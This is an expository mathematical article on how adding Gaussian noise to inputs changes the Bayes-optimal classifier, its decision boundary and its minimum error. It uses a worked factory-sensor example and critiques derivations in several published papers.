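# How Gaussian Input Noise Changes the Bayes-Optimal Classifier and Its Error

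## Predicting a label from an input, and adding Gaussian noise to the input

Classification is the task of predicting a label from an input, such as whether an email is spam from its text. In the simplest case, the label Y is either 0 or 1. We treat the input X and label Y as random, with a joint distribution that determines how often each input occurs and how often each label comes with it. If the same input sometimes has label 0 and sometimes label 1, no predictor can always be right. The lowest achievable error rate depends only on the joint distribution. Adding Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow the bell curve) to the inputs changes this distribution, which changes the best predictor and generally raises the lowest achievable error rate.

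A made-up example illustrates most of the definitions. A factory checks parts with a sensor that gives a reading X between 0 and 3, and the label Y is 1 if the part is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The class priors are the shares of sound and faulty parts, here 60% and 40%. The class-conditional densities p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the readings for sound and faulty parts, where a density gives probability per unit of length. Here both are constant on each of three stretches of length 1, so the density on a stretch equals the probability that a reading from that class falls there.

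| Reading | p₀ (sound) | p₁ (faulty) | All parts | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The last column is the clean-optimal predictor η(x) = E[Y | X = x], the conditional expectation of the label given the input. This is the average of Y over all cases whose input is x, and since Y is only ever 0 or 1, the average equals the probability that Y is 1. Bayes' rule computes it from the other columns. With π for the prior of label 1,

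η(x) = π p₁(x) / (π p₁(x) + (1 − π) p₀(x)).

For a reading between 2 and 3, η is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9. A reading between 1 and 2 is equally likely for sound and faulty parts, so η stays at the prior, 0.4. No readings fall below 0 or above 3, so the distribution doesn't determine η there.

### The best prediction and its error

What counts as the best predictor depends on how one scores it. Suppose first that the predictor f may return any number and that its score is the expected squared error, E[(f(X) − Y)²]. Writing f − Y as (f − η) + (η − Y) and expanding the square gives

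E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − η(X))²] + E[(η(X) − Y)²].

The cross term is zero because, once X is fixed, f(X) − η(X) is a constant and η(X) − Y averages to zero by the definition of η. The second term on the right doesn't involve f, and the first is zero when f = η, so η is the best predictor. In the lecture notes *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Kakade proves the identity for any real-valued label and adds that predictors reaching the minimum can differ only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The minimum squared error is the average variance of Y given X, which for a 0/1 label is E[η(1 − η)]. In the factory it comes to 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.12. Ignoring the sensor and predicting 0.4 for every part gives an error of 0.24.

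Now suppose the predictor must answer 0 or 1 and is scored by its misclassification rate, the probability of a wrong answer. At an input x, answering 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and answering 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The best rule, called the Bayes classifier, gives the answer less likely to be wrong at every x, so it answers 1 when η(x) is above 1/2 and 0 when it is below. Its misclassification rate, the Bayes error, is E[min(η, 1 − η)], a formula that *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) credits to Cover (1968). The factory's Bayes classifier flags a part when the reading is above 2, and the Bayes error is 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.16.

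A classifier that departs from the Bayes rule at x raises its probability of error there by |2η(x) − 1|, which is small when η(x) is near 1/2. Flagging the middle stretch as well would raise the factory's error only from 16% to 20%. Only such departures add error, so a poor estimate of η can still give an optimal classifier. Estimates of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.6 on the three stretches lead to the same decisions as the true values and the same 16% error, though the squared error rises from 0.12 to about 0.163.

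The minimum squared error always lies between half the Bayes error and the whole of it, because η(1 − η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η times the larger, and the larger is between 1/2 and 1. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also calls the minimum squared error the "Bayes error", so comparing published figures requires checking which loss they refer to.

In real problems η is unknown, and practitioners have to infer it from training data. The Bayes error is still useful to estimate, because it shows how much of a model's error comes from the model and how much from the difficulty of the task. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, point out that when a model is already close to the optimum, further training or a larger model is unlikely to help. One way to estimate the Bayes error is to collect soft labels, which are values of η at sampled inputs,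 and average min(η, 1 − η) over them. Soft labels can be obtained, for example, by averaging many annotators' answers. The method doesn't need the inputs themselves.

A classifier can have a low error rate and still do badly on one class. The factory's optimal classifier wrongly flags 5% of sound parts but misses 32.5% of faulty ones, and if faults were very rare, a rule that never flagged anything would have an error rate near zero. Ushio and colleagues therefore work with measures such as the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within the two classes. The theory of input noise mostly concerns the plain error rate and the squared error.

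### Gaussian noise, convolution and covariance

A standard Gaussian variable Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its cumulative distribution function Φ(t) is the probability that Z is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, and by symmetry Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159. Formulas for error rates and robustness guarantees under Gaussian noise nearly always use Φ or its inverse Φ⁻¹.

For an input with d coordinates, Z stands for d independent standard Gaussians, and input noise of level σ produces

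X_σ = X + σZ.

Each coordinate gets its own independent error of standard deviation σ. The density of the noise is

φ_σ(z) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. Only the length enters the formula, so the noise favours no direction. Statisticians call such noise isotropic. Z is independent of both X and Y, and the label stays as it was: a faulty part remains faulty however badly the sensor reads it. (Label noise, which flips Y and leaves X alone, is a different problem.) The class priors therefore don't change either.

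The density of the inputs does change. A noisy input lands at x' if the clean input was some x and the noise happened to be exactly x' − x. Adding up over all x gives

(p * φ_σ)(x') = ∫ p(x) φ_σ(x' − x) dx,

the convolution of the input density p with the noise density. In general, the density of a sum of two independent variables is the convolution of their densities. Take noise with σ = 0.5 in the factory. The density at the reading 1.5 was 0.2, and it rises to about 0.26, because probability leaks in from the busier stretches on either side. At −0.5, where no clean reading can fall, the density is now about 0.08.

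We can also convolve φ_σ with a function that isn't a density, such as a predictor. The result at x is the predictor's average output over Gaussian noise around x. This differs from adding noise to the data, although both operations use the same symbol.

When the input X has more than one coordinate, its covariance matrix Σ = E[(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ] describes its spread, where μ is the mean. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries are the covariances between them. The variance of X along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the components of X are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

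Adding independent noise to an input with covariance Σ gives X_σ the covariance Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by σ², so the relative increase is largest in the directions where the input varies least. Suppose the factory measures each part with two sensors of the same kind, whose readings each have variance 0.84 and have covariance 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 1.34, along the direction in which both readings rise together, and 0.34, along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Noise with σ = 0.5 raises the first to 1.59, an increase of about 19%, and the second to 0.59, an increase of about 74%.

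### Perturbations that an adversary picks

An adversarial perturbation, unlike random noise, is a small change δ to the input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The size of δ is usually limited, and the natural measure of size with Gaussian noise is the Euclidean (l2) length, ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of risk. The standard risk is the misclassification rate described earlier. The robust risk is the probability that some perturbation of length at most ε makes the prediction wrong, so an input counts as correctly classified only if the prediction is right throughout its ε-neighbourhood.

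The Bayes classifier need not be the best one under the second score. In the factory example, suppose an adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.1. The Bayes classifier's threshold is 2, so the adversary can make it misclassify any part with a reading between 1.9 and 2.1, whatever the true label. Its robust error is 0.199. Moving the threshold down to 1.9 lowers the robust error to 0.184, because fewer parts have readings near the new threshold, but raises the ordinary error from 0.16 to 0.164.

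The best label at one reading now depends on how many parts have readings nearby, so we cannot choose it separately at each x. Dobriban and colleagues give a starker example with three Gaussian classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ, holding 35%, 30% and 35% of the cases. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around 0 to the middle class, but in their illustration a classifier that never predicts the middle class has lower robust risk.

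In high dimensions, random noise is typically much longer than an adversarial perturbation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and noise with σ = 0.25 on each has a typical length of σ√d, nearly 14. But along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. An adversary limited to a perturbation of length 0.5 can put all of it in the one direction that changes the prediction fastest.

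### Why people add noise on purpose, and three predictors to keep apart

Engineers add noise to inputs for two main reasons. The first is to regularize a model, so that it doesn't fit accidents of its training set. Training on randomly shifted copies of each example discourages predictions that change sharply between nearby inputs. The second is to certify robustness. Randomized smoothing runs any base classifier f on many noisy copies of an input x and outputs the class that f returns most often. The prediction of the resulting smoothed classifier g provably cannot change within some distance of x, called the certified radius. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, report that smoothing a network trained without noise gives poor accuracy, so practitioners train the base classifier on noisy data first.

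This leaves three predictors that are easy to mix up. The clean-optimal predictor η(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the best one given the clean input. The noise-optimal predictor η_σ(x') = E[Y | X_σ = x'] is the best one given only the noisy input. The noise-averaged predictor (η * φ_σ)(x) is the average of η over noisy copies of x.

The noise-optimal and noise-averaged predictors generally differ, because a noisy input is evidence about the noise, but an appendix of the paper by Pal and Sulam sets them equal. In the factory, a noisy reading of −0.5 must include a downward error of at least 0.5, whereas the noise-averaged predictor gives upward and downward errors the same weight. The noise-averaged predictor also depends on values of η below 0 and above 3, which the clean data do not determine.

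## The best predictor when only the noisy input is seen

If only the factory's noisy readings remain, the noise-optimal predictor η_σ(x') = E[Y | X_σ = x'] takes over the role of η, for the same reasons. We still need a way to compute η_σ from η and the input density p, which describe the clean data.

### From η to η_σ

Someone who already knew X would learn nothing more about the label from X_σ, because the noise is independent of X and Y. So E[Y | X, X_σ] = η(X). If we know only X_σ, we have to average η(X) over whatever X could still be:

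η_σ(x') = E[η(X) | X_σ = x'].

This needs the density of the clean input given the noisy one, which comes from Bayes' rule. A clean input x occurs with density p(x), and the noise carries it to x' with density φ_σ(x' − x). Hence

p(x | x') = p(x) φ_σ(x' − x) / (p * φ_σ)(x').

The denominator is the density of the noisy input, and dividing by it makes the expression integrate to 1. Putting this into the average gives

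η_σ(x') = ∫ η(x) p(x) φ_σ(x' − x) dx / ∫ p(x) φ_σ(x' − x) dx = ((ηp) * φ_σ)(x') / (p * φ_σ)(x').

So η_σ(x') is a weighted average of η, with each clean input x weighted by how common it is times how likely the noise is to turn it into x'. Even a clean input very close to x' gets almost no weight if inputs like it are very rare.

In the factory with σ = 0.5, the weights on the three stretches come out like this:

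| Noisy reading | Weight on 0 to 1 (η = 0.1) | Weight on 1 to 2 (η = 0.4) | Weight on 2 to 3 (η = 0.9) | η_σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

η is undefined at a reading of −0.5, but η_σ is defined there. The true reading was almost certainly between 0 and 1, and the part is probably sound. At 2, the threshold for clean readings, η_σ is 0.67. It crosses 1/2 at about 1.68, so the best rule for noisy readings flags parts that read between 1.68 and 2, which would be cleared if the readings had no noise.

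The same weights appear in denoising, where the target is the clean input. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, shows that the best denoiser under squared error is the conditional expectation E[X | X_σ = x'], which is the average above with x in place of η(x).

The best predictor averages η over the plausible clean inputs, whereas denoising first and then applying η evaluates η at their average. The two agree when η is linear over those inputs, but not in general.

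### One convolution per class

At every x, the product η(x)p(x) equals π p₁(x), the density of faulty parts times their share. Substituting this into the numerator, and splitting p into its two classes in the denominator, gives

η_σ(x') = π (p₁ * φ_σ)(x') / (π (p₁ * φ_σ)(x') + (1 − π) (p₀ * φ_σ)(x')).

This is the original formula for η with each class density convolved separately and the priors unchanged. It is easier to use when there is a model of each class. For example, if both classes are Gaussian, both convolutions are Gaussian too, and the best classifier has a closed form.

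*Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) uses the class-by-class version for diagnostic tests, where the input is a measurement such as an antibody level and the noise comes from the instrument. The paper points out that noise can change the best way to divide up the measurements. A laboratory that switches to a noisier instrument may therefore have to move its cut-offs, even though the patients are the same.

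### What training on noisy copies aims at

In practice nobody has p. A training set has n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and noise training picks one at random, adds noise to its input and keeps its label. In 1991 Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, worked out which function has the smallest squared error under this procedure. With Gaussian noise it is

m(x') = Σᵢ yᵢ φ_σ(x' − xᵢ) / Σᵢ φ_σ(x' − xᵢ),

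a weighted average of the training labels in which nearby examples count most. Statisticians know it as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It is also the formula for η_σ, with the training set standing in for the true distribution: the sums replace the integrals, and yᵢ replaces η(xᵢ). The input density hasn't vanished from it. It enters through the number of training points near x', because a crowded region contributes more terms to both sums.

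Koistinen and Holmstrom then compared the estimator with actual networks. In one task, four-dimensional inputs came from two equally likely Gaussian classes with different spreads, for which the Bayes error is 11.6%. With 44 training examples, the average error was 28.1% for an ordinary network, 18.9% for a network trained on noisy copies, and 20.1% or 20.7% for kernel regression (the formula computed directly), depending on how they chose the amount of noise. With 176 examples, the errors were 21.0%, 14.5% and 16.4%, respectively.

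The noise-trained network did slightly better than m, the function it was supposed to approximate. This can happen because m is the best predictor for noisy copies of the training points, not for fresh examples. The results show how far m can be from the Bayes classifier when n is small. The rest of this section is about the true η_σ, assuming p is known.

### What changes without the weighting by p

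The noise-averaged predictor is

(η * φ_σ)(x') = ∫ η(x) φ_σ(x' − x) dx = E[η(x' + σZ)].

It has the noise density in it, but p is missing. To see what difference that makes, write the noise-optimal predictor in the same style. Because φ_σ is symmetric, η_σ(x') equals E[η(x' + σZ) p(x' + σZ)] / E[p(x' + σZ)]. Subtracting one from the other gives

η_σ(x') − (η * φ_σ)(x') = Cov(η(x' + σZ), p(x' + σZ)) / E[p(x' + σZ)].

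The gap is positive if the more common inputs near x' tend to have higher η, and negative if they tend to have lower η. In the factory example, at a reading of 1.5, η_σ is 0.40 and the average is 0.43, because the most common nearby readings have few faults.

Confusing the two predictors would barely change the factory's decisions, because both cross 1/2 at about the same reading. In other problems, the same mistake can substantially increase the error rate.

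### An example with different boundaries

Let X be Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and let the label be 1 exactly when X is positive. The clean input determines the label, so η is 0 below zero and 1 above it. Suppose we then add Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to X.

Given a noisy value x', the clean input is again Gaussian. The prior and the noise have the same variance, so the mean of X given x' is halfway between x' and 1, and the variance is 1/2. The probability that X is positive is therefore

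η_σ(x') = Φ(((x' + 1)/2) / √(1/2)) = Φ((x' + 1)/√2).

The noise-averaged predictor is the probability that x' + Z is positive, which is Φ(x').

At x' = 0 the noise-optimal value is Φ(0.707) = 0.76 and the averaged value is 0.5. Most clean inputs lie above 0, so a noisy value of 0 more likely came from a positive clean input than a negative one. The noise-optimal predictor crosses 1/2 at x' = −1 and the averaged one at x' = 0, so they predict opposite classes between those two points.

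The error rates are easy to compute here because X and X_σ are jointly Gaussian. Answering 1 when x' is above −1 is wrong 13.3% of the time. The averaged predictor, which answers 1 when x' is above 0, is wrong 18.2% of the time. Always answering 1 would be wrong less often than that, because only 15.9% of clean inputs are negative.

In this example, denoising the input before classifying it happens to give the right label, but with too much confidence. The best estimate of X at x' = 0 is 0.5, and η(0.5) = 1, so this method gives label 1 a probability of 1, when the correct probability is 0.76.

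### When the two predictors agree

If p is constant over every clean input that the noise could plausibly have moved to x', it cancels from the numerator and denominator, and η_σ(x') = (η * φ_σ)(x'). The example above approaches this case when the inputs are widely spread. If X has variance 100 and everything else stays the same, the noise-optimal boundary moves from −1 to −0.01, and η_σ(0) drops from 0.76 to 0.504.

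Small noise has a similar effect where η and p are smooth. Expanding both predictors in σ shows that the gap is approximately σ² ∇η(x') · ∇log p(x'). It shrinks with the square of the noise level, and what counts is how steeply the logarithm of p changes in the direction in which η changes. (The example has a jump in η, so this expansion doesn't apply at the boundary there.)

When the inputs are uniformly distributed on a bounded region, the two approach exact agreement only far from the edges. Near an edge, the average gives weight to inputs that never occur. At a factory reading of −0.5, 84% of the weight falls on such inputs.

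It is also harder to be far from every edge in many dimensions. Suppose images have 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the noise has σ = 0.25. Even a mid-grey value is only two standard deviations from either end of its range, so adding noise to any image almost always pushes some pixels out of range. The density of natural images is also far from flat, since a uniform distribution over pixel values would mostly produce static.

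### How the input density gets lost in published derivations

The claim that the noise-optimal predictor is a plain convolution appears in print more than once. Pal and Sulam give a derivation in Appendix B of their paper, and the slip is easy to locate. They write h for η and V for the noise, and begin by splitting over the possible values of the noise:

When only the noisy input X + V is seen, the probability that Y = 1 is an average over the possible noise values, weighted by their density given the observed input:

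P(Y = 1 | X + V = x) = ∫ P(Y = 1 | X + V = x, V = v) p_{V | X + V}(v | x) dv.

The left side is conditional on X + V = x, so the weight on the right has to be the density of V given X + V = x. The right side instead uses p_V, the density of V before the noisy input is seen. These densities differ because V is independent of X but not of X + V. In the Gaussian example, the noise has mean −1/2 and variance 1/2 given the noisy input x' = 0, while p_V has mean 0 and variance 1.

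The remaining steps are correct. If X + V = x and V = v, then the clean input was x − v, and the probability of label 1 is h(x − v). Averaging this probability over v with the correct weight, p_V(v) p(x − v) / (p * p_V)(x), gives the ratio formula, while using p_V as the weight gives h * p_V. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2023 contains the same appendix, and the paper's theorems take the thresholded convolution as the classifier that ideal noise training would produce.

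*Stochastic positional embeddings improve masked image modeling* (Bar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar mistake. The paper trains an image model to predict hidden patches of a picture while adding Gaussian noise to the code for each patch's position, and it includes a short proposition about the best predictor under such noise. The proof correctly derives E[Y | R = r] = Σₓ E[Y | X = x] p(x | r), where R is the noisy input, but then treats p(x | r) as a Gaussian centred on r. The noise actually makes p(r | x) a Gaussian centred on x. Swapping the two is valid when p(x) is flat, but the proposition doesn't state this condition.

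The error affects little in that paper. The proposition is meant to show that noise makes the best predictor smooth over neighbouring positions, and an average weighted by p also does so, but with different weights. The reported gains, such as 1.7 percentage points on ImageNet image classification with one model size, come from experiments.

The convolution statement is much older than either paper. In 1992 Reed, Marks and Oh wrote in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training with noise makes the "effective target function" the convolution of the actual target with the noise density. In their appendix, which is more careful than the abstract, they correctly explain that the network learns the average target given the noisy input, because different clean inputs can produce the same noisy input. They write that the convolution follows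 if the training data "covers the entire input space".

That condition, read literally, isn't enough, because the data would have to cover the space evenly. A Gaussian input with mean 1 and variance 1 covers the whole line, but the convolution still puts the boundary in the wrong place. The paper's example is a step-function target with Gaussian noise, which gives a Gaussian cumulative distribution function. In the example above, this function is Φ(x'), the averaged predictor.

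*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) words this better. It describes the effective target as a smoothed version of the discrete training set, which approximates a smoothed version of the true target only if the training set describes that target well. The book still doesn't mention the input density p, but its description of the effective target as a smoothed training set is correct for any p, because the Nadaraya–Watson formula smooths the training set.

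None of this affects the main result of the 1992 paper, which concerns a different quantity: the average output of a fixed network when noise hits a known input x. Here the plain convolution is the right operation, because x is given and only the noise is random. For a hidden unit with output Φ(wᵀx − θ), the average over noise of level σ is

Φ((wᵀx − θ) / √(1 + σ²‖w‖²)),

so one can obtain it by shrinking the unit's weights and threshold. For a network with one hidden layer of such units and a linear output, this gives the average of the whole network exactly. Reed and colleagues checked it on a network with two inputs and three hidden units. Averaging over 2,000 noisy samples at each of 64 × 64 grid points took about 20 hours on a 1992 personal computer, and rescaling the weights took a few seconds. The results differed by 0.0145 in root mean square.

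Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, state the assumptions behind the same formula. They treat an attacked input x' as evidence about an unknown clean input x and predict the label by averaging over x, as this section does, but with an attacker in place of the sensor. Their Proposition 2 recovers randomized smoothing as a special case when the model uses its single most probable parameter values, the attack adds isotropic Gaussian noise, and the prior over the clean input is uniform. The clean input given x' is then Gaussian and centred at x', so the prediction is the model's output averaged over Gaussian noise added to x'.

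The uniform prior removes p. Over an unbounded space, this prior isn't a probability distribution, since a constant density can't integrate to 1, but the calculation still works. Randomized smoothing doesn't rely on this prior. Its guarantee holds for any base classifier and does not imply that the average is the best prediction.

The proposition has a second gap, unrelated to p. It yields an average of probabilities, while randomized smoothing, as Arce and colleagues define it, takes a majority vote of labels. Suppose the base classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. Label 1 wins the vote, but its average probability is 0.36, which favours label 0. The two methods give the same label if the base classifier outputs only probabilities of 0 or 1.

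The supplement also includes a case with a prior that isn't flat. The clean input x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σₓ², and the target is θx plus noise. If the attack only adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² and θ is known, the best prediction from the noisy input x' is θx' times σₓ² / (σₓ² + σ²), which is half of θx' when the two variances are equal. With a flat prior, the best prediction would be θx', because noise with mean zero doesn't change the average of a linear function.

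For general inputs they suggest replacing p with the training set, which gives the Nadaraya–Watson formula again, with the model's predicted probabilities in place of the labels. They note that this requires keeping the whole training set available at prediction time, and that for many realistic attacks one can't evaluate the density of x' given x. With Gaussian noise that density is easy to evaluate, but high dimension causes another problem. At σ = 0.25, if the squared distances from x' to two training images differ by 1, the closer image gets about 3,000 times the weight, so the nearest training image would usually determine the prediction by itself.

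## How the smallest achievable error grows with the noise

In the factory, when readings have noise of σ = 0.5, the best rule flags a part if its reading is above 1.68. This rule is wrong on 20.2% of parts, compared with 16% for the best rule on clean readings. Keeping the old threshold of 2 would raise the error rate to 21.6%. The noise also raises the minimum squared error from 0.12 to 0.149. As σ goes to infinity, the readings become useless and the best prediction for every part is the prior, 0.4. The minimum error rate approaches its maximum of 40%, and the minimum squared error approaches its maximum of 0.24.

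Neither error can ever fall on the way up, whatever the distribution of the clean data.

### More noise is an extra step

Let σ < τ be two noise levels. Variances of independent Gaussians add, so we can make X_τ by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² − σ² to X_σ. The label Y affects X_τ only through X, and X affects X_τ only through X_σ. The sequence Y → X → X_σ → X_τ is therefore a Markov chain, which means that once we know X_σ, X_τ gives no further information about the label.

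The law of total variance splits the variance of Y given X_τ into two parts. Taking expectations gives

E[Var(Y | X_τ)] = E[Var(Y | X_σ)] + E[Var(η_σ(X_σ) | X_τ)].

The left side is the minimum squared error at the higher noise level, and the first term on the right is the minimum squared error at the lower level. The last term is a variance, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if X_τ determines η_σ(X_σ). Gaussian noise can move any X_σ to any X_τ, so this happens only when η_σ is constant, meaning the input carries no information about the label. In every other case the squared error strictly rises.

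Guo, Wu and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation in Gaussian Noise*, use the same chain for a related problem, recovering X itself from a noisy observation. They also show that seeing the less noisy X_σ is equivalent to seeing X_τ together with a second observation of X, whose independent noise has variance v satisfying 1/v = 1/σ² − 1/τ². For example, reducing the noise from τ = 1 to σ = 0.5 is equivalent to adding an observation with noise variance 1/3.

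The Bayes error at noise level σ is no higher than at any τ > σ. A data-processing argument is enough to show this, because processing an observation further cannot add information about the label. Anyone who has X_σ can add the missing noise and then apply the best classifier for X_τ, with the same error rate it has on X_τ. The best classifier for X_σ does at least as well.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give a direct proof for any number of classes, which they use to argue that certified accuracy on images has a ceiling. A Bayes classifier is right with a probability equal to the integral of the largest class density at each point. Convolving each density first and then taking the largest can't give more than taking the largest first and then convolving, because the maximum of several averages is at most the average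 of the maxima. Convolving with a probability density also leaves the total integral unchanged. So the probability of being right can't go up. (Their printed proof leaves out the class priors. With unequal priors each density needs its prior as a weight, and the same steps go through.)

This proof works for noise of any shape, but it only compares noisy data with clean data. It therefore doesn't support Zhang and Sun's further claim that the Bayes error grows with the size of the neighbourhood over which they spread each input evenly. Suppose the inputs lie on a long row of whole numbers, with label 0 on the even ones and label 1 on the odd ones, and the noise is uniform on an interval centred at zero. If the interval has length 2, each noisy value could have come from one even and one odd number, and the error is 50%. If it has length 3, each noisy value could have come from three consecutive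 numbers, two of which share a label, so the error drops to about 33%. Uniform noise of length 3 isn't uniform noise of length 2 plus independent noise, so there is no Markov chain between the two levels, whereas there always is one between two levels of Gaussian noise.

### The exact rate

The argument so far gives the direction of change but not its rate. For the squared error, an exact formula gives the rate, and it is easiest to state in terms of the noise variance s = σ². Let X_s be the noisy input, p_s its density and η_s the noise-optimal predictor, and let q_s = (ηp) * φ_σ, so that η_s = q_s / p_s.

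Convolving any function with a Gaussian of variance s gives a function u_s that obeys the heat equation,

∂u_s/∂s = ½ Δu_s,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in all coordinates. The noise variance plays the part of time, and the function spreads out as heat does in a metal bar. Both p_s and q_s are convolutions of this kind.

The minimum squared error is M(s) = E[Y²] − E[η_s(X_s)²] = E[Y²] − ∫ q_s²/p_s dx. Differentiating q_s²/p_s with respect to s and substituting the heat equation gives

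M′(s) = −∫ (η_s Δq_s − ½ η_s² Δp_s) dx.

Integration by parts moves one derivative off each Δ:

M′(s) = ∫ ∇η_s · (∇q_s − η_s ∇p_s) dx.

Since q_s = η_s p_s, the bracket equals p_s ∇η_s, and therefore

**M′(s) = E‖∇η_s(X_s)‖².**

The error grows at a rate equal to the average squared slope of the best predictor. This rate can't be negative, which gives a second proof that the error never decreases as the noise grows.

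Klartag and Putterman (2021), in *Spectral monotonicity under Gaussian convolution*, prove the formula when p is log-concave, meaning that log p never curves upwards on a convex region, as with a Gaussian or a uniform density on a ball. They need this condition to control functions that may be unbounded. For a 0/1 label, the formula holds for any p when s > 0, because η_s stays between 0 and 1 and the derivatives of p_s and q_s are integrable, so integration by parts leaves no boundary terms.

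Take a case where we know everything: Y = X, with X standard Gaussian. (The label isn't 0/1 here, but the derivation never used that.) The best estimate of X from a noisy value x' is η_s(x') = x'/(1 + s), and its error is

M(s) = s/(1 + s).

The slope of η_s is 1/(1 + s) everywhere, so the formula gives a rate of 1/(1 + s)², which matches the derivative of the error, s/(1 + s). At s = 1 the error is 0.5 and the rate is 0.25. At s = 3 the error is 0.75 and the rate is about 0.06. Guo and colleagues show that any non-Gaussian input with variance 1 gives a smaller error at the same noise level.

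The slowdown in this example is typical of log-concave inputs. Let V(s) be the variance of η_s(X_s), which is the part of the label's variance that the noisy input still explains. An intermediate theorem of Klartag and Putterman, applied to η minus its mean, implies that M′(s)/V(s) never rises with s. Each further unit of noise variance therefore removes no larger a share of the remaining explained variance than the unit before it.

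By contrast, a little noise barely raises the smallest achievable error when the inputs are clustered, as when X is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the label is its sign. Guo and colleagues show that the error for this input decays as exp(−1/(2s)), where s = σ² is the noise variance. This factor is about 0.0003 at σ = 0.25 and 0.14 at σ = 0.5. The accuracy lost per unit of variance is therefore nearly zero at first and becomes large only later.

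How the error grows at low noise also depends on η. If η and p are smooth, the error is approximately M(0) + s·E‖∇η(X)‖² for small s, so the increase is proportional to σ². (Training on slightly noisy inputs adds a penalty of the same form to the loss.) If η has a jump, the initial slope in s is infinite and the increase is proportional to σ instead. In the last section's example, where X is Gaussian with mean 1 and the label is 1 when X is positive, the Bayes error is about 0.19σ for small σ, or 1.9% at σ = 0.1.

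### What the slope of the best predictor measures

The rate formula is more useful if we know where η_s is steep. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso, Poor and Shamai, 2021) gives an identity that shows where. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix K, and U is any quantity related to the noisy observation only through X. Under mild conditions on the size of U, the gradient of E[U | noisy observation] is K⁻¹ times the conditional covariance of X and U given that observation.

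With U = Y and K = σ²I, this becomes

∇η_σ(x') = Cov(X, Y | X_σ = x') / σ².

This follows from the ratio formula for η_σ. The gradient of φ_σ(x' − x) with respect to x' is φ_σ(x' − x)(x − x')/σ², and the quotient rule combines the two resulting averages into a covariance.

For a 0/1 label the covariance takes a simple form. Let m₁(x') be the average clean input behind x' among cases with label 1, and m₀(x') the same for label 0. Then

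∇η_σ(x') = η_σ(x') (1 − η_σ(x')) (m₁(x') − m₀(x')) / σ².

The predictor is steep where the label is uncertain and the average clean inputs under the two labels are quite different. Its gradient points from the average under label 0, m₀, to the average under label 1, m₁. Dividing this gradient by η_σ(1 − η_σ) gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(η_σ/(1 − η_σ)), which equals (m₁ − m₀)/σ².

We can check the identity on the last section's example. At σ = 1 and x' = −1, the clean input given x' has mean 0 and variance 1/2, so η_σ is 0.5. Given x', the clean input averages 0.564 when it is positive and −0.564 when it is negative. The identity therefore gives a slope of 0.25 × 1.128 = 0.282, which matches the derivative of Φ((x' + 1)/√2) at that point.

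Putting the identity into the rate formula gives

M′(s) = E[η_s² (1 − η_s)² ‖m₁ − m₀‖²] / s².

Noisy inputs whose label is nearly certain add almost nothing to the smallest achievable error, however far the noise has moved them. This explains the clustered example, where small noise leaves almost no doubt about which cluster an input came from.

### Where the two errors part ways

The minimum squared error rises whenever noise mixes inputs with different values of η, but the Bayes error can stay the same. Suppose η is 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the other half. The minimum squared error is the average of 0.09 and 0.24, which is 0.165, and the Bayes error is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25. If the noise is strong enough to mix the halves completely, the best prediction under squared error is 0.25 everywhere, and the minimum squared error rises to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The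 Bayes error stays at 0.25 because the best label is 0 for every input both before and after the mixing.

The function min(η, 1 − η) is linear on each side of 1/2, so averaging values of η raises the Bayes error only when the values lie on both sides. Under Gaussian noise, the error therefore keeps rising as the noise grows, as long as label 1 is more likely at some noisy inputs and label 0 at others. Once the same label is more likely at every noisy input, the error stays at the share of the rarer class.

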